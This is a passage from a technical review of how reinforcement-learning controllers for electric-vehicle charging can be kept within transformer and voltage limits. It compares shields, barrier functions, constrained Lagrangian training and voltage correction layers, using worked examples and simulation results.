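For a controller that has not yet charged anything, this gives:

| Time | Total power within the transformer's limit | Safe action set |
|---|---|---|
| 01:45 | 0–44 kW | 0–44 kW |
| 02:00 | 0–44 kW | 44 kW only |
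| 02:15 | 0–44 kW | Empty |

Uncertainty means the shield must start charging earlier. If household demand might rise by 4 kW and stay there, only 40 kW is guaranteed for charging, and the shield must start by 01:30. If all the drivers might also leave at 06:00, it must start by 00:30. When cars have different departure times, no single formula gives the latest start time, but *Smoothed Least-Laxity-First Algorithm for EV Charging* (2021) notes that a linear program can check whether a feasible schedule exists.

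This problem occurs in real car parks. In *Real-Time Electric Vehicle Smart Charging at Workplaces* (2022), the scheduling algorithm used overly optimistic departure times and put off charging until the cheap evening hours. The fix was to make every car charge for its first hour, but many employees plug in at about eight in the morning, so the forced charging could exceed the transformer's capacity. The rule protected drivers but left out the transformer's limit, and a safe action set has to satisfy both limits at once.

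Sometimes S is empty from the start. *Deadline-Aware Electric Vehicles Charging with Distribution Transformer Overload Mitigation* (2026) simulates a 100 kW transformer serving so many cars that it cannot meet all their charging needs before they leave. A shield cannot help in this case until someone decides which requirement to relax. The study relaxes the transformer limit, allowing short overloads of up to 120 kW.

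### Barrier functions and predictive filters

Solving a game over every state is easy when there are 602 states. But a model of ten cars with ten possible charge levels each has ten billion states, even before it includes the grid. Control engineers therefore use methods that avoid listing the states.

One is the control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define as a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At every state, some available action must satisfy

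dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but must slow down as it gets closer and stop at the edge. A filter then applies the action nearest to the policy's proposal that meets the condition, an operation known as projection.

For the ten cars, a natural choice is h = 44(7 − t) − E, the slack in kilowatt-hours. Suppose the designer lets the slack shrink by at most a tenth every quarter of an hour. The condition becomes P ≥ 44 − 0.4h. At midnight the slack is 88 kWh, so the filter requires at least 8.8 kW, and this minimum rises as the slack shrinks. The cars start charging early at low power, and never reach the point at 02:00 when only full power would finish the job in time. However, the policy loses some freedom to wait for cheap electricity.

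Ames and colleagues show that a barrier function also steers the system back if noise or model error pushes it out of the safe set. This works only if a strong enough action is available. Once the ten cars have negative slack, the condition requires more than 44 kW, which the transformer can't supply. Finding a suitable h is also harder in general than it is here. According to Schoellig and colleagues, barrier functions are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and usually cover only part of the true safe set.

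A predictive safety filter does more of its computation while the system is running. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter searches at each step for a plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, respects every limit for N steps and ends in a terminal set, a region already known to be safe. If it finds one, it applies the plan's first action. If not, it continues with the last plan it found, and when that runs out it switches to a controller that keeps the system in the terminal set.

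The terminal set matters as much as the number of steps. A filter that plans an hour ahead and ignores what comes afterwards would let the ten-car controller wait past 02:00. With the terminal condition E ≤ 44(7 − t), the same filter would start charging on time.

For power systems, *CommonPower* (2024) generates filters of this type automatically from a model of the local grid, and *HetGPS* (2026) applies one to the voltage effects of home charging. All these filters depend on their model. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that "minor deviations can lead to failure of the filter". They add a recovery problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and guides the system back towards safety, although the system may exceed its limits in the meantime.

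### What probabilistic shields guarantee

Drivers can leave without warning, so a shield that allows only actions certain to avoid a violation might block nearly everything except immediate full-power charging. Probabilistic shields allow a small risk. For each action, the shield of Könighofer and colleagues computes the chance of a violation within the next k steps. It blocks the action if that chance is too far above the chance for the safest available action.

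This kind of test does not bound the total risk, because the risks can add up even when the shield finds each decision tolerable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the safest policy has a 10% chance of failure, while a policy that takes the riskier option twice, each time with the shield's permission, has a 27.1% chance.

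Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield can keep the total risk within a threshold and still permit every policy that does so. For example, with a permitted risk of 50%, a coin toss might lead to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the threshold, but one that takes it in both rooms does not. After heads, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done after tails, so it must either block an acceptable policy or risk admitting an unacceptable one. Classical shields avoid this problem because their permitted risk is zero.

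The new shields allow somewhat fewer actions in order to keep the safety guarantee. In one test, a device had to serve requests before its battery ran out, with a permitted risk of 1%. A shield that judged each action separately allowed nearly every action and left the risk at 47.9%. One of the new shields, which builds up a record of permitted behaviour as it runs, held the risk to 1.0% and allowed 79% of actions, slightly more than a classical shield's 77%. This shield still needs the exact probability of every transition.

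A charging operator would have to estimate those probabilities from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares shields that treat such estimates as exact with shields that plan for the worst case within a confidence interval. With small and moderate samples, the first kind often missed the required safety level. The second kind always met it, though with too few samples the program sometimes couldn't build one. The tests used up to 20,000 samples of each action in each state, and an operator could collect that many only in a simulator, not from cars parked on a street.

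Other researchers try to do without a full model. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and the paper's theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. The method made training considerably safer in simulated navigation, but a learned prediction gives an operator less assurance than a proof from a known model.

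### When checking one step ahead is enough

Grid limits work best as a shield when transformer loading is the only concern and other demand always fits within the rating. The controller can then stay safe by stopping all charging at any moment. Every state within the limit therefore has a safe continuation, so S and X are the same set, and the shield only has to check the next step, without solving a game or planning the whole night's charging. For example, if a 42 kW transformer feeds houses drawing 20 kW, the cars may use up to 22 kW, less a margin for any rise in household demand before the next decision.

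*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) applies a one-step check to whole power networks. Its shield simulates each proposed action and rejects it if any line would exceed its rating. This keeps the network safe over time only if an acceptable action always remains at the next step. A charging operator can rely on stopping the load as that action, but a network operator can't count on being able to do so.

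Zero charging can also be unsafe for a fleet. For example, if solar panels have pushed a street's voltage to 1.11 p.u., idle cars do nothing to lower it. Charging the cars would lower it, but only if their batteries have room, so a controller that filled them all by noon no longer has that option.

With V2G, a transformer may stay within its rating only because the cars are supplying power. Suppose the houses behind a 42 kW transformer draw 50 kW while cars on the same side supply 10 kW. The transformer carries 40 kW, but it would carry 50 kW if the cars stopped. Here, too, safety depends on earlier decisions, because the cars must have enough stored energy to last until demand falls. A fleet that has promised reserve must likewise keep energy and battery space available.

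Departure targets rule out zero charging in the ten-car example because the designer included them in the safety specification. If the designer put them in the reward instead, stopping charging would always be safe, and the shield would become a simple cap. It would still protect the transformer, but it would not stop a policy from leaving all ten drivers without enough charge.

### From a limit to a shield

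A limit gives a shield its specification. To build the shield, an operator must add a model, measurements, look-ahead, authority to override the controller's action, and a fallback action.

The model converts charging power into the quantity that the limit restricts. For a transformer limit, the model can be a sum of loads, but for a voltage limit it must include the layout and resistance of the cables. The shield uses measurements to determine the system's current state, and these can be the hardest part to obtain. The 600-port controller of Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues works without battery levels and departure times, but a shield needs them, or at least reliable bounds on them, to guarantee that cars will be ready on time.

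A shield has to look ahead as far as an action's consequences extend, which is one step for a simple loading cap and five hours for the ten cars. A well-chosen barrier function or terminal set can replace the five-hour look-ahead with a single condition, but someone has to derive that condition from the deadlines.

A shield has authority when every command must pass through it before reaching a charger. An alarm that alerts an engineer to an overload doesn't have this authority. At Green Energy Park, the site controller sits between the cloud planner and the chargers, so it would be a natural place for a shield.

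Finally, the fallback action must be ready when the shield rejects a proposal or can't finish its calculation in time. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on how long their shield takes, so they recommend it only where the system has a safe alternative, such as waiting. The ten cars can safely wait at 01:45, but at 02:00 their only safe fallback is to charge at 44 kW.

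## Does training with grid limits as constraints keep a controller within them?

A shield needs a model, measurements and a fallback action for as long as the controller runs. Many researchers try to avoid this by building the grid's limits into training, so that the trained policy seldom proposes an unsafe action. In simulations, this has reduced overloads to fewer than one day in a hundred but hasn't eliminated them.

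### Fixed penalties

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation:

r′ = r − w·c

Here r is the original reward, c is the size of the violation, and w is a weight that the designer fixes before training.

On the 42 kW transformer from the first section, the houses draw 20 kW, which leaves 22 kW for the cars, but the operator has bought 44 kW. With a penalty of w per kilowatt of overload, the policy maximises −(44 − P)² − w(P − 22) for any charging power P above 22 kW, which gives P = 44 − w/2. A weight of 20 gives 34 kW, an overload of 12 kW. A weight of 44 brings charging down to exactly 22 kW. But if the houses draw 30 kW on a colder evening, a weight of 44 still gives 22 kW of charging and overloads the transformer by 10 kW, and preventing that overload would take a weight of 64.

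The penalty weight sets a trade-off between two goals but doesn't specify the limit. This is the main objection in *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against fixed penalties in deep learning. In its worked example, finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs. Weights also rarely carry over from one problem to another, and a designer with several constraints has to tune all the weights together.

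A very large penalty weight causes a different failure. The policy can't foresee household demand exactly, so it stays far below the limit to avoid the penalty and leaves cars uncharged. Su and colleagues describe both failures, and add that a penalised policy may hover around the limit and occasionally cross it.

### Constraints with an adjustable price

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the limit apart. The designer sets a budget d for violations, and training searches for the policy that solves

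maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

J is the expected total reward, as before. The terms c₀, c₁ and so on are the violations at successive steps, for example in kilowatt-hours of overload. E denotes the average over everything that might happen during the day.

The usual way to solve this problem is to turn the constraint back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

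L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training improves the policy at the current λ, measures the average violation Ĉ, and then updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a penalty weight learned during training. It rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they are below it. The designer can therefore state the limit in kilowatt-hours without choosing the weight by hand.

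However, the penalty weight on violations lags behind the policy's behaviour. If it rises too slowly, violations continue, and by the time they stop the weight may be too high. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced these swings to the update rule, which responds only to the accumulated total of past violations, and added terms for the latest violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller for the weight that also estimates disturbances.

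The charging method of Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, called TC-CPL, uses the accumulated total and the latest violation:

Ξ ← Ξ + 2v, then λ = Ξ + 5v

Here v is the mean daily overload, in kilowatt-hours, over the latest batch of simulated days, and Ξ is the running total, which starts at 10. If the first batch averages 3 kWh of overload, Ξ becomes 16 and the penalty weight rises to 31. If the next batch averages 1 kWh, Ξ becomes 18 and the penalty weight falls to 23.

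### What a bound on the average allows

A policy can meet a budget of 1 kWh a day by overloading the transformer by 1 kWh every day or by 100 kWh on one day in a hundred. On the 42 kW transformer, the second pattern could mean four hours at 67 kW. A bound at every interval would forbid both patterns, because it requires c = 0 at each step of each day.

Tomashevskiy (2026) warns in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can satisfy its expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe actions. The budget also applies from the start of the day, so a morning with few violations can offset an evening with many, as *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out. That paper proposes making the constraint hold again from every situation the policy can reach.

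A controller can have a low average safety cost and still incur a high cost in some runs. *Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. One Lagrangian method had a mean safety cost of only 1.02 and a 90% quantile of zero, but its 99% quantile was 39, so nearly all of the cost came from a few bad runs.

Setting the budget to zero doesn't guarantee that a trained controller will never overload the grid. In theory it would, because overload can't be negative, so an average of zero means no overload on any day that could occur. But training covers a finite number of simulated days, and a neural network meets the constraint only approximately. The multiplier also has no natural level at which to settle, because it never falls when no policy can do better than zero overload. For these reasons, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, who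 set their budget to zero, claim no guarantee for any single interval.

Some grid limits can be met on average. Transformer ageing accumulates over years, and the European voltage standard allows 5% of each week's readings to fall outside its narrower band. Su and colleagues accept cumulative constraints where brief deviations are harmless, but note that most power system limits must hold at every instant. Even the voltage standard applies to each street and week separately, while the expectation in J_c is taken over all the days in the simulator.

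### A district with 600 chargers

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues ran the most detailed test of constrained training for charging, in a simulated district with 600 charging ports. The simulation combines a Dutch feeder with recorded charging behaviour and has about 1,000 sessions a day. The limits at some of its 122 substations drop for part of the day, when customers are asked to cut demand.

TC-CPL builds on soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and has two multipliers. One penalizes any overload, and the other penalizes any shortfall in mean satisfaction, the charge a car leaves with as a fraction of the charge expected. The operating requirement is 0.95, but training uses a target of 0.98 and assumes each transformer has 5% less capacity than it does. The policy adjusts the commands of Round-Robin, the existing rule-based dispatcher, and its training starts from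 a record of Round-Robin's decisions.

The team trained five copies from different random seeds and tested them all on the same 100 days:

| Controller | Overload (kWh/day) | Days with an overload | Tracking error (kWh/day) | Energy delivered (kWh/day) | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-Robin | 3.59 | 77% | 3,411 | 9,891 | 0.959 |
| PPO, trained only to track the purchased power | 0.98 | 59% | 7,502 | 5,846 | 0.845 |
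| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.0041 | 3.4% | 12,036 | 1,269 | 0.686 |
| TC-CPL with fixed prices | 0.0019 | 0.6% | 2,526 | 11,514 | 0.988 |
| TC-CPL with self-adjusting prices | 0.0017 | 0.4% | 2,494 | 11,510 | 0.989 |
| Optimum with the whole day known in advance | 0 | 0% | 1,562 | 11,740 | 0.994 |

TC-CPL overloaded a transformer in only two quarter-hours across the 500 simulated days, by at most 3.2 kW, or 1.35% of that transformer's limit. Round-Robin overloaded transformers 200 times in 100 days, by up to 34.2 kW. TC-CPL also followed the purchased power more closely than Round-Robin and delivered 16% more energy. The share of cars leaving with less than 80% of the expected charge fell from 6.2% to 1.8%.

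The spread of the results implies that one of the five trained networks caused both overloads. An operator cannot tell from the training procedure whether a network will cause overloads.

In the district scenario, penalty weights set by hand and never tuned did just as well as the self-adjusting multiplier, so self-adjustment deserves less credit than the method's name suggests. The choice of weights mattered more in the study's other scenario, where 20 ports and some households share a single 42 kW transformer. In shorter training runs there, raising the fixed weight on poor service from 5 to 50, while leaving the overload weight at 10, increased the share of overloaded days from 4% to 27%. The original pair of weights served drivers slightly better than the multiplier did, but the team had to test several pairs to find that out. The multiplier's practical advantage is that one setting worked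 in both scenarios. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) reports a similar benefit for bus depots, where Lagrangian training converged faster than a hand-tuned penalty and kept violations near zero afterwards.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each training update to a small change that should keep the policy within its budget. When the policy is outside the budget, CPO makes a recovery update aimed only at reducing violations. On the district, CPO nearly eliminated overload, but it delivered about a ninth of the energy that TC-CPL did, and almost 94% of cars left with less than 95% of their expected charge. Its transformer overload per megawatt-hour delivered was about twenty times that of TC-CPL.

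This is a weak test of CPO in general, because the team didn't tune it or give it a service constraint, and every update on the district was a recovery update. But it clearly shows what can happen when overload is the only constraint.

### Overloads in training and with bad data

A multiplier can respond only to violations that have already happened. Early in training, TC-CPL overloaded transformers in both scenarios, and it overloaded the single transformer more than Round-Robin did. Starting from Round-Robin's decisions didn't prevent this, partly because Round-Robin ignores transformer limits. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues conclude that training should take place in a simulator.

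The constraint must also be achievable. When the policy could change Round-Robin's commands by only a quarter of the full range, some overload became unavoidable. On the single transformer, the policy overloaded on 37% of days, while the constraint's multiplier kept rising towards its cap. A multiplier that never settles may mean that no available policy can meet the limit.

A trained policy also depends on its measurements. The team tested this on the single transformer by corrupting the data that the policy received:

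| Data received by the policy | Days with an overload | Worst overload (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6% | 0.48 |
| Port status wrong 10% of the time | 13.4% | 8.46 |
| Port data 15 minutes late | 22.6% | 7.15 |
| Household load one interval old | 6.4% | 3.40 |
| Household load understated by 20% | 4.4% | 1.65 |

(The worst overload is an average over the five networks.) With late port data, the mean overload rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0014 to about 0.16 kWh a day, but this was still less than a tenth of Round-Robin's 1.86 kWh. Much of the increase comes from the policy's design, which adjusts only the ports where its data show a car charging. If the data show an occupied port as empty, that port receives Round-Robin's original command, which does not account for the transformer.

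### The same limit, enforced at dispatch

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues also tried an optional layer, which they call a projection, that corrects commands before they reach the chargers. It subtracts the household load from the transformer's limit to find the power available for cars, then calculates the most that the commanded currents could draw. If that exceeds the available power, it scales all the commands down by the same factor. With 22 kW available and four cars each told to charge at 11 kW, every car would get 5.5 kW.

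On the single transformer, this layer removed all of TC-CPL's remaining overload and reduced the energy delivered by 0.035%. It also removed all of Round-Robin's overload, but reduced the energy delivered by 1.9%. So a simple dispatcher with a few lines of arithmetic stayed within the limit as well as the learned policy did.

Service was also close. Projected Round-Robin had a tracking error of 102.3 kWh a day and a mean satisfaction of 0.971, while the fully trained TC-CPL, without the projection, had 122.2 kWh and 0.985. The team tested the projection on policies with a fifth of the usual training, which had scored 123.6 kWh and 0.970 without it. Projected Round-Robin tracked better than those unprojected policies and gave practically the same service.

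An operator with one transformer and good load data therefore has no reason to adopt reinforcement learning just to meet the transformer limit. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger on the district, where Round-Robin left 18% of the requested energy undelivered and TC-CPL left 4.5%. The team didn't test the projection there, but because it only reduces charging, it would be unlikely to close that gap.

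The projection depends on the current household load but not on a network model. A similar layer for voltage would need a network model, so designers have more reason to rely on training to keep voltage within limits.

### Training for voltage

*Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale EV Smart Charging* (Orfanoudakis, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2025) keeps a fixed penalty but gives the learner better information about it. An ordinary algorithm such as TD3 learns by trial and error how charging affects voltage. The paper's version, PI-TD3, includes the equations for battery charging and power flow in the training program, so it can calculate how a small change in charging now would alter voltages and rewards over the next 20 or more steps. The penalty for a voltage 0.01 p.u. outside the range of 0.95–1.05, at one point of the network for one quarter-hour, is equivalent to €500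 of electricity.

In a simulated network with 34 buses (connection points) and 150 vehicle-to-grid chargers, PI-TD3 produced an average of 104.2 voltage violations per bus over 50 scenarios. Ordinary TD3 produced 127.8, and charging every car as fast as possible produced 169.5. Drivers received 95.6% of their target charge under PI-TD3 and 90.2% under TD3.

The network was overloaded on purpose and had 106.6 violations per bus even with no charging. PI-TD3 therefore charged the cars without making a failing network noticeably worse. Even MPC with perfect knowledge of the future left 98.7 violations. These figures support PI-TD3 as a better way to learn from a penalty, but they don't show whether it would keep a healthy network within its limits. In a larger test with 123 buses and 500 chargers, PI-TD3 matched or slightly beat the same MPC on voltage.

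PI-TD3 uses no power-flow equations after training, but it needs the load at every bus and each car's battery level and departure time. Few network operators would share all of that. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on a simulated 33-bus network with four charging stations of ten chargers each. Each station has its own policy, which receives the voltages and loads only at its own bus and the adjacent ones. The policies are trained centrally, with a Lagrange multiplier, and then act independently.

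In 100 test runs, this method, TL-MAPPO, had an average voltage violation of 0.0042 p.u. per five-minute step, compared with 0.0061, 0.0078 and 0.0093 for three other multi-agent methods. It also left less demand unmet, 0.58 kWh per car compared with 0.76 for the best of the others. This is useful progress on very little data, but the method still violates voltage limits, and nothing checks the stations' actions while they operate.

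Using a single multiplier is also a weakness. Huang and colleagues combine voltage violations and unmet demand into one cost with one budget, so a policy can stay within the budget by charging cars more fully while letting the voltage get worse. TC-CPL avoids this by setting separate budgets for overload and service.

Lagrangian training can produce a policy that satisfies its constraints in every test. In an earlier study, *Network-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Optimal EV Charging Control*, Wu, Scaglione and colleagues tested one such policy on 1,000 samples from a 14-bus network. It satisfied the constraints in all of them, while a policy trained without constraints did so in 83.87%. However, the study's simplified power-flow model leaves out voltage magnitudes.

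### Solving the grid equations at every step

Some methods called constrained reinforcement learning do much of their constraint handling while the controller runs. *Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boundary for Spatio-Temporal Vehicle-to-Grid Scheduling* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents one with two layers. In the upper layer, a learned policy proposes generator outputs and some of the voltages. A solver then finds the remaining voltages from the full power-flow equations, and a correction step moves the result back inside any limit it breaks.

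The lower layer divides the charging power among the cars. For each one it calculates a minimum,

P_min = max(0, E − n·P_max)

where E is the energy the car still needs, n the number of hourly steps left after the current one, and P_max the car's highest charging rate. The formula forces a car to charge once waiting any longer would make its target unreachable. Despite the study's title, the cars never discharge.

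| Network | Method | Time to solve (s) | Power-balance error | Charging demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | MPC | 309 | 0 | 100% |
| 14 buses | Two-layer method | 1.0 | 0.0020 | 100% |
| 14 buses | CPO | 0.005 | 0.7710 | 68.6% |
| 141 buses | MPC | 5,173 | 0 | 100% |
| 141 buses | Two-layer method | 5.0 | 0.4138 | 100% |
| 141 buses | CPO | 0.005 | 164.25 | 75.2% |

The two-layer method costs 7–13% more to operate than MPC but is up to about a thousand times faster. The other learned methods, including two with Lagrange multipliers, were faster still, but they left larger power-balance errors on every network and met between 66% and 92% of charging demand. Every method stayed within the inequality limits, such as those on voltage, so the tests provide little evidence about which does this best.

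If a schedule has an error in its power balance, the grid can't carry it out as planned, and some generator has to make up the difference. The two-layer method's error is about 200 times as large on 141 buses as on 14, which seems inconsistent with the study's description of it as near zero.

The charging minimum is also calculated for each car separately. In the previous section's example of ten cars sharing 44 kW, the formula would let all ten wait until 05:00 and then require them to draw 110 kW together. The upper layer would have to start them earlier, but the formula doesn't require it to.

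The method also needs an accurate grid model and control over generators, which a charging company lacks. Its good results are better evidence for calculating limits while the controller runs than for including them in training.

### When is constrained training enough?

Constrained training suits an operator who lacks a model of the local grid and can tolerate an occasional small violation. The designer needs a simulator to train the policy, but the finished policy needs only its measurements to run. It is also fast. PI-TD3 takes about 10 milliseconds per decision, while Orfanoudakis and colleagues estimate that an equivalent MPC would take minutes. TC-CPL's performance on the district would be good enough for a transformer that can safely exceed its limit by a few percent for a quarter of an hour.

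Training with grid limits as constraints is not enough for a fuse, a trip setting or any other limit where a single violation does the damage. A test on 100 days can't rule out a failure that happens once in several years, and the average result may not hold for the particular trained network an operator installs. The constraints also cover only the limits the designer included. TC-CPL has no voltage constraint, so a policy could keep every transformer within its rating and still pull the voltage too low at the end of a street.

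Constrained training can still reduce how much a runtime check curtails charging. On the single transformer, the share of energy lost to the projection was about fifty times as large for Round-Robin as for TC-CPL, because the learned policy seldom proposed an overload. Tomashevskiy likewise treats constrained training and runtime checks as complementary, and turns an average budget into a check on each action. The check divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and replaces any action whose estimated cost is higher. In simulated driving, a version that also tightened this threshold in heavy traffic cut the collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The method's guarantee requires an accurate estimate of each action's cost and an acceptable fallback in every situation.

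Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues set similar conditions for TC-CPL. They would use it only if data on the ports and household load are reliable and it is retrained when a site's layout or load changes. Where even small overloads are unacceptable, they would add the projection.

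## Does correcting actions before they reach the chargers work better?

In simulations, correcting a policy's actions just before they reach the chargers has kept voltage closer to the allowed range than training alone, and one study recorded no violations. The results depend on how accurate the model behind the correction is and how much the correction may change the policy's proposed action. The layer that removed TC-CPL's remaining transformer overload needed only the household load, but a voltage layer needs a model of the feeder.

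### A linear model of voltage

Take a cable that runs from a substation to a group of chargers. If the chargers draw power P and reactive power Q, the voltages at the two ends satisfy

V₂² = V₁² − 2(R_c·P + X·Q) − (R_c² + X²)(P² + Q²)/V₂²

V₁ is the voltage at the substation, V₂ the voltage at the chargers, and R_c and X are the cable's resistance and reactance. The last term comes from losses in the cable. It makes the equation awkward to use, because V₂ appears on both sides and P is squared. LinDistFlow, a standard approximation for feeders without loops, drops this term:

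V₁² − V₂² = 2(R_c·P + X·Q)

The left side equals (V₁ − V₂)(V₁ + V₂). Both voltages are close to the nominal voltage V, so their sum is close to 2V, which gives the earlier formula for the voltage drop along a street:

ΔV/V ≈ (R_c·P + X·Q)/V²

Suppose ten 11 kW chargers at the end of a 0.1 ohm cable draw 110 kW at 400 V. If we ignore reactive power, they lower the voltage by 0.1 × 110,000/160,000, or 0.069 p.u. If the substation supplies 1.00 p.u. and the lower limit is 0.95 p.u., the voltage can drop by only 0.05 p.u., so the cars can draw at most 0.05 × 160,000/0.1 = 80,000 W, or 80 kW.

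On a feeder with branches, a car affects a house's voltage through the stretch of cable they share on the way to the substation. If that stretch has resistance R_bi for house b and car i, the car lowers the voltage at the house by about R_bi·P_i/V². Since R_bi is never negative, reducing a car's charging never lowers the voltage anywhere in this model.

### The nearest acceptable charging plan

The correction layer looks for the plan closest to the policy's proposal that respects every voltage limit:

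minimise ½ Σᵢ (P_i − u_i)²

subject to Σᵢ R_bi·P_i/V² ≤ m_b for every house b, and 0 ≤ P_i ≤ P_max for every car i.

Here u_i is the power that the policy proposes for car i, P_i is the corrected power, and m_b is the remaining voltage allowance at house b. This is a quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear constraints. Standard solvers handle it quickly, and it has exactly one solution whenever some plan meets the constraints. If the houses alone have pulled the voltage below the limit, slowing the charging can't raise it enough, and the layer needs a fallback or cars that can discharge.

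For the ten cars at the end of the cable, the program cuts each charger from 11 kW to 8 kW, bringing their total to 80 kW. The cuts are unequal when the cars are at different points along the cable. Suppose five of them charge halfway along it, where R_bi is 0.05 ohms, and other demand has reduced the allowance to 0.04 p.u. The program gives the halfway cars 9.5 kW each and the cars at the end 8.0 kW each. Drivers at the end lose twice as much power because each kilowatt cut there raises the voltage twice as much. Equal cuts would be fairer, but they would reduce the fleet's total power by 24.7 kW instead of 22.2 kW.

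The dropped loss term also matters at the limit. An exact calculation gives a voltage of 0.947 p.u. when the ten cars draw 80 kW, and the true maximum is 76 kW. A layer that relies only on the linear formula will therefore allow small violations, so it needs a safety margin.

### An 18-node network with no violations

Hou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks*, add a layer of this kind to a learned policy. Their method, DF-SRL, is for a network operator that can ask an aggregator at each node to raise or lower its power by up to 50 kW. The policy is meant to keep every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. while using as little of this flexibility as possible. The simulation includes electric cars as part of the load, and the policy doesn't schedule individual vehicles.

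The layer predicts the voltages each proposed action would produce. If all the voltages are acceptable, it passes the action through. Otherwise, it solves the quadratic program. It also runs during training, so even the first random actions of an untrained policy caused no violations.

The team tested DF-SRL on a low-voltage network with 18 nodes, using 30 days that were not in the training data:

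| Method | Average violations | Gap to optimal cost | Computing time per day (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-SRL | 0 | 11.6% | 29.0 |
| PPO | 12 | 44.3% | 15.4 |
| TD3 | 14 | 35.9% | 15.7 |
| DDPG | 15 | 37.2% | 15.7 |
| DDPG with a learned correction layer | 19 | 67.1% | 25.0 |
| SAC | 23 | 56.1% | 16.0 |

DF-SRL is TD3 with the correction layer added, so comparing the two shows the layer's effect most directly. The layer eliminated the violations and brought the cost much closer to that of an optimiser with a perfect forecast. It nearly doubled the computing time, but a decision still took only about 0.3 seconds.

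A correction based on a poor model can be worse than none. The learned layer in the table used random trials to estimate how each action affects voltage, without using the network's layout or resistances. DDPG had more violations and higher costs with this layer than without it. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) also uses a learned correction, for power-electronic links between feeders, and derives probabilistic bounds on its safety.

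Hou and colleagues found the safety margin essential. With a margin of 0.001, the policy still violated limits during training, while margins of 0.002 and 0.005 prevented this. The larger of these made the result about 5% more costly. On networks of 18 to 124 nodes, the linear model's voltage errors stayed below 0.002 p.u. over a year of data, which the team takes as support for the 0.002 margin. However, the published equations apply the margin to the squared voltage, where 0.002 corresponds to a voltage difference of only about 0.001 p.u., so the margin may cover less of the error than the team's comparison suggests.

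These are the best voltage results for a learned controller so far, but the test conditions were favourable. The layer had the correct layout and resistances of the simulated network, and it could adjust power by 50 kW in either direction at every node. A charging fleet can often adjust its power much less, particularly when few cars are plugged in or their batteries are low. The team tested control only on the 18-node network and used the larger networks just to measure the model's error.

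### Up to 3,218 cars

*HetGPS* applies a similar correction to home charging on a much larger scale. It uses five nested sections of a model of a real Australian urban feeder, ranging from 200 to 3,218 houses. Every house has a car that can charge and discharge, and the controller sets each car's power once an hour.

All the cars share one neural network. For each car, it receives the battery level, the departure time, the electricity price, the household's recent load and solar output, and a summary of nearby voltages and power flows. The policy and the model that estimates voltage risk together have 383,702 learned parameters, regardless of fleet size. A conventional network that controlled all 3,218 cars centrally would need about 65 million.

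After the policy proposes a power for each car, a filter predicts the voltages at all the houses. If any voltage would leave the range of 0.95–1.05 p.u., the filter adjusts the charging in the direction that LinDistFlow indicates. The learned risk model estimates how severe the problem is and caps the change to any car's command at between 20% and 35% of the charger's rated power. Finally, fixed service rules adjust the commands so that cars are ready for departure.

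The study compared this adaptive cap with a fixed cap of 35% and with no voltage filter, over 100 days and three separately trained policies. The service rules stayed on in every case. The table gives violations as a percentage of house-hours, each being one house for one hour:

| Cars | No filter | Fixed cap | Adaptive cap | Departures with enough charge, adaptive cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.74% | 2.68% | 3.44% | 99.35% |
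| 664 | 6.95% | 1.94% | 1.95% | 99.93% |
| 1,236 | 6.38% | 1.51% | 1.50% | 99.10% |
| 2,239 | 5.03% | 0.80% | 0.89% | 99.06% |
| 3,218 | 3.93% | 0.98% | 0.52% | 99.12% |

The filter reduced violations on every network. On the largest one, voltage was out of range for about 400 house-hours a day with the adaptive cap, compared with about 3,000 without a filter. The European voltage standard allows 10% either side of nominal, which is wider than the range used here, so many of these hours would be legal in Europe. The study counts a car as ready if its battery is within ten percentage points of the target, which makes the departure figures lenient.

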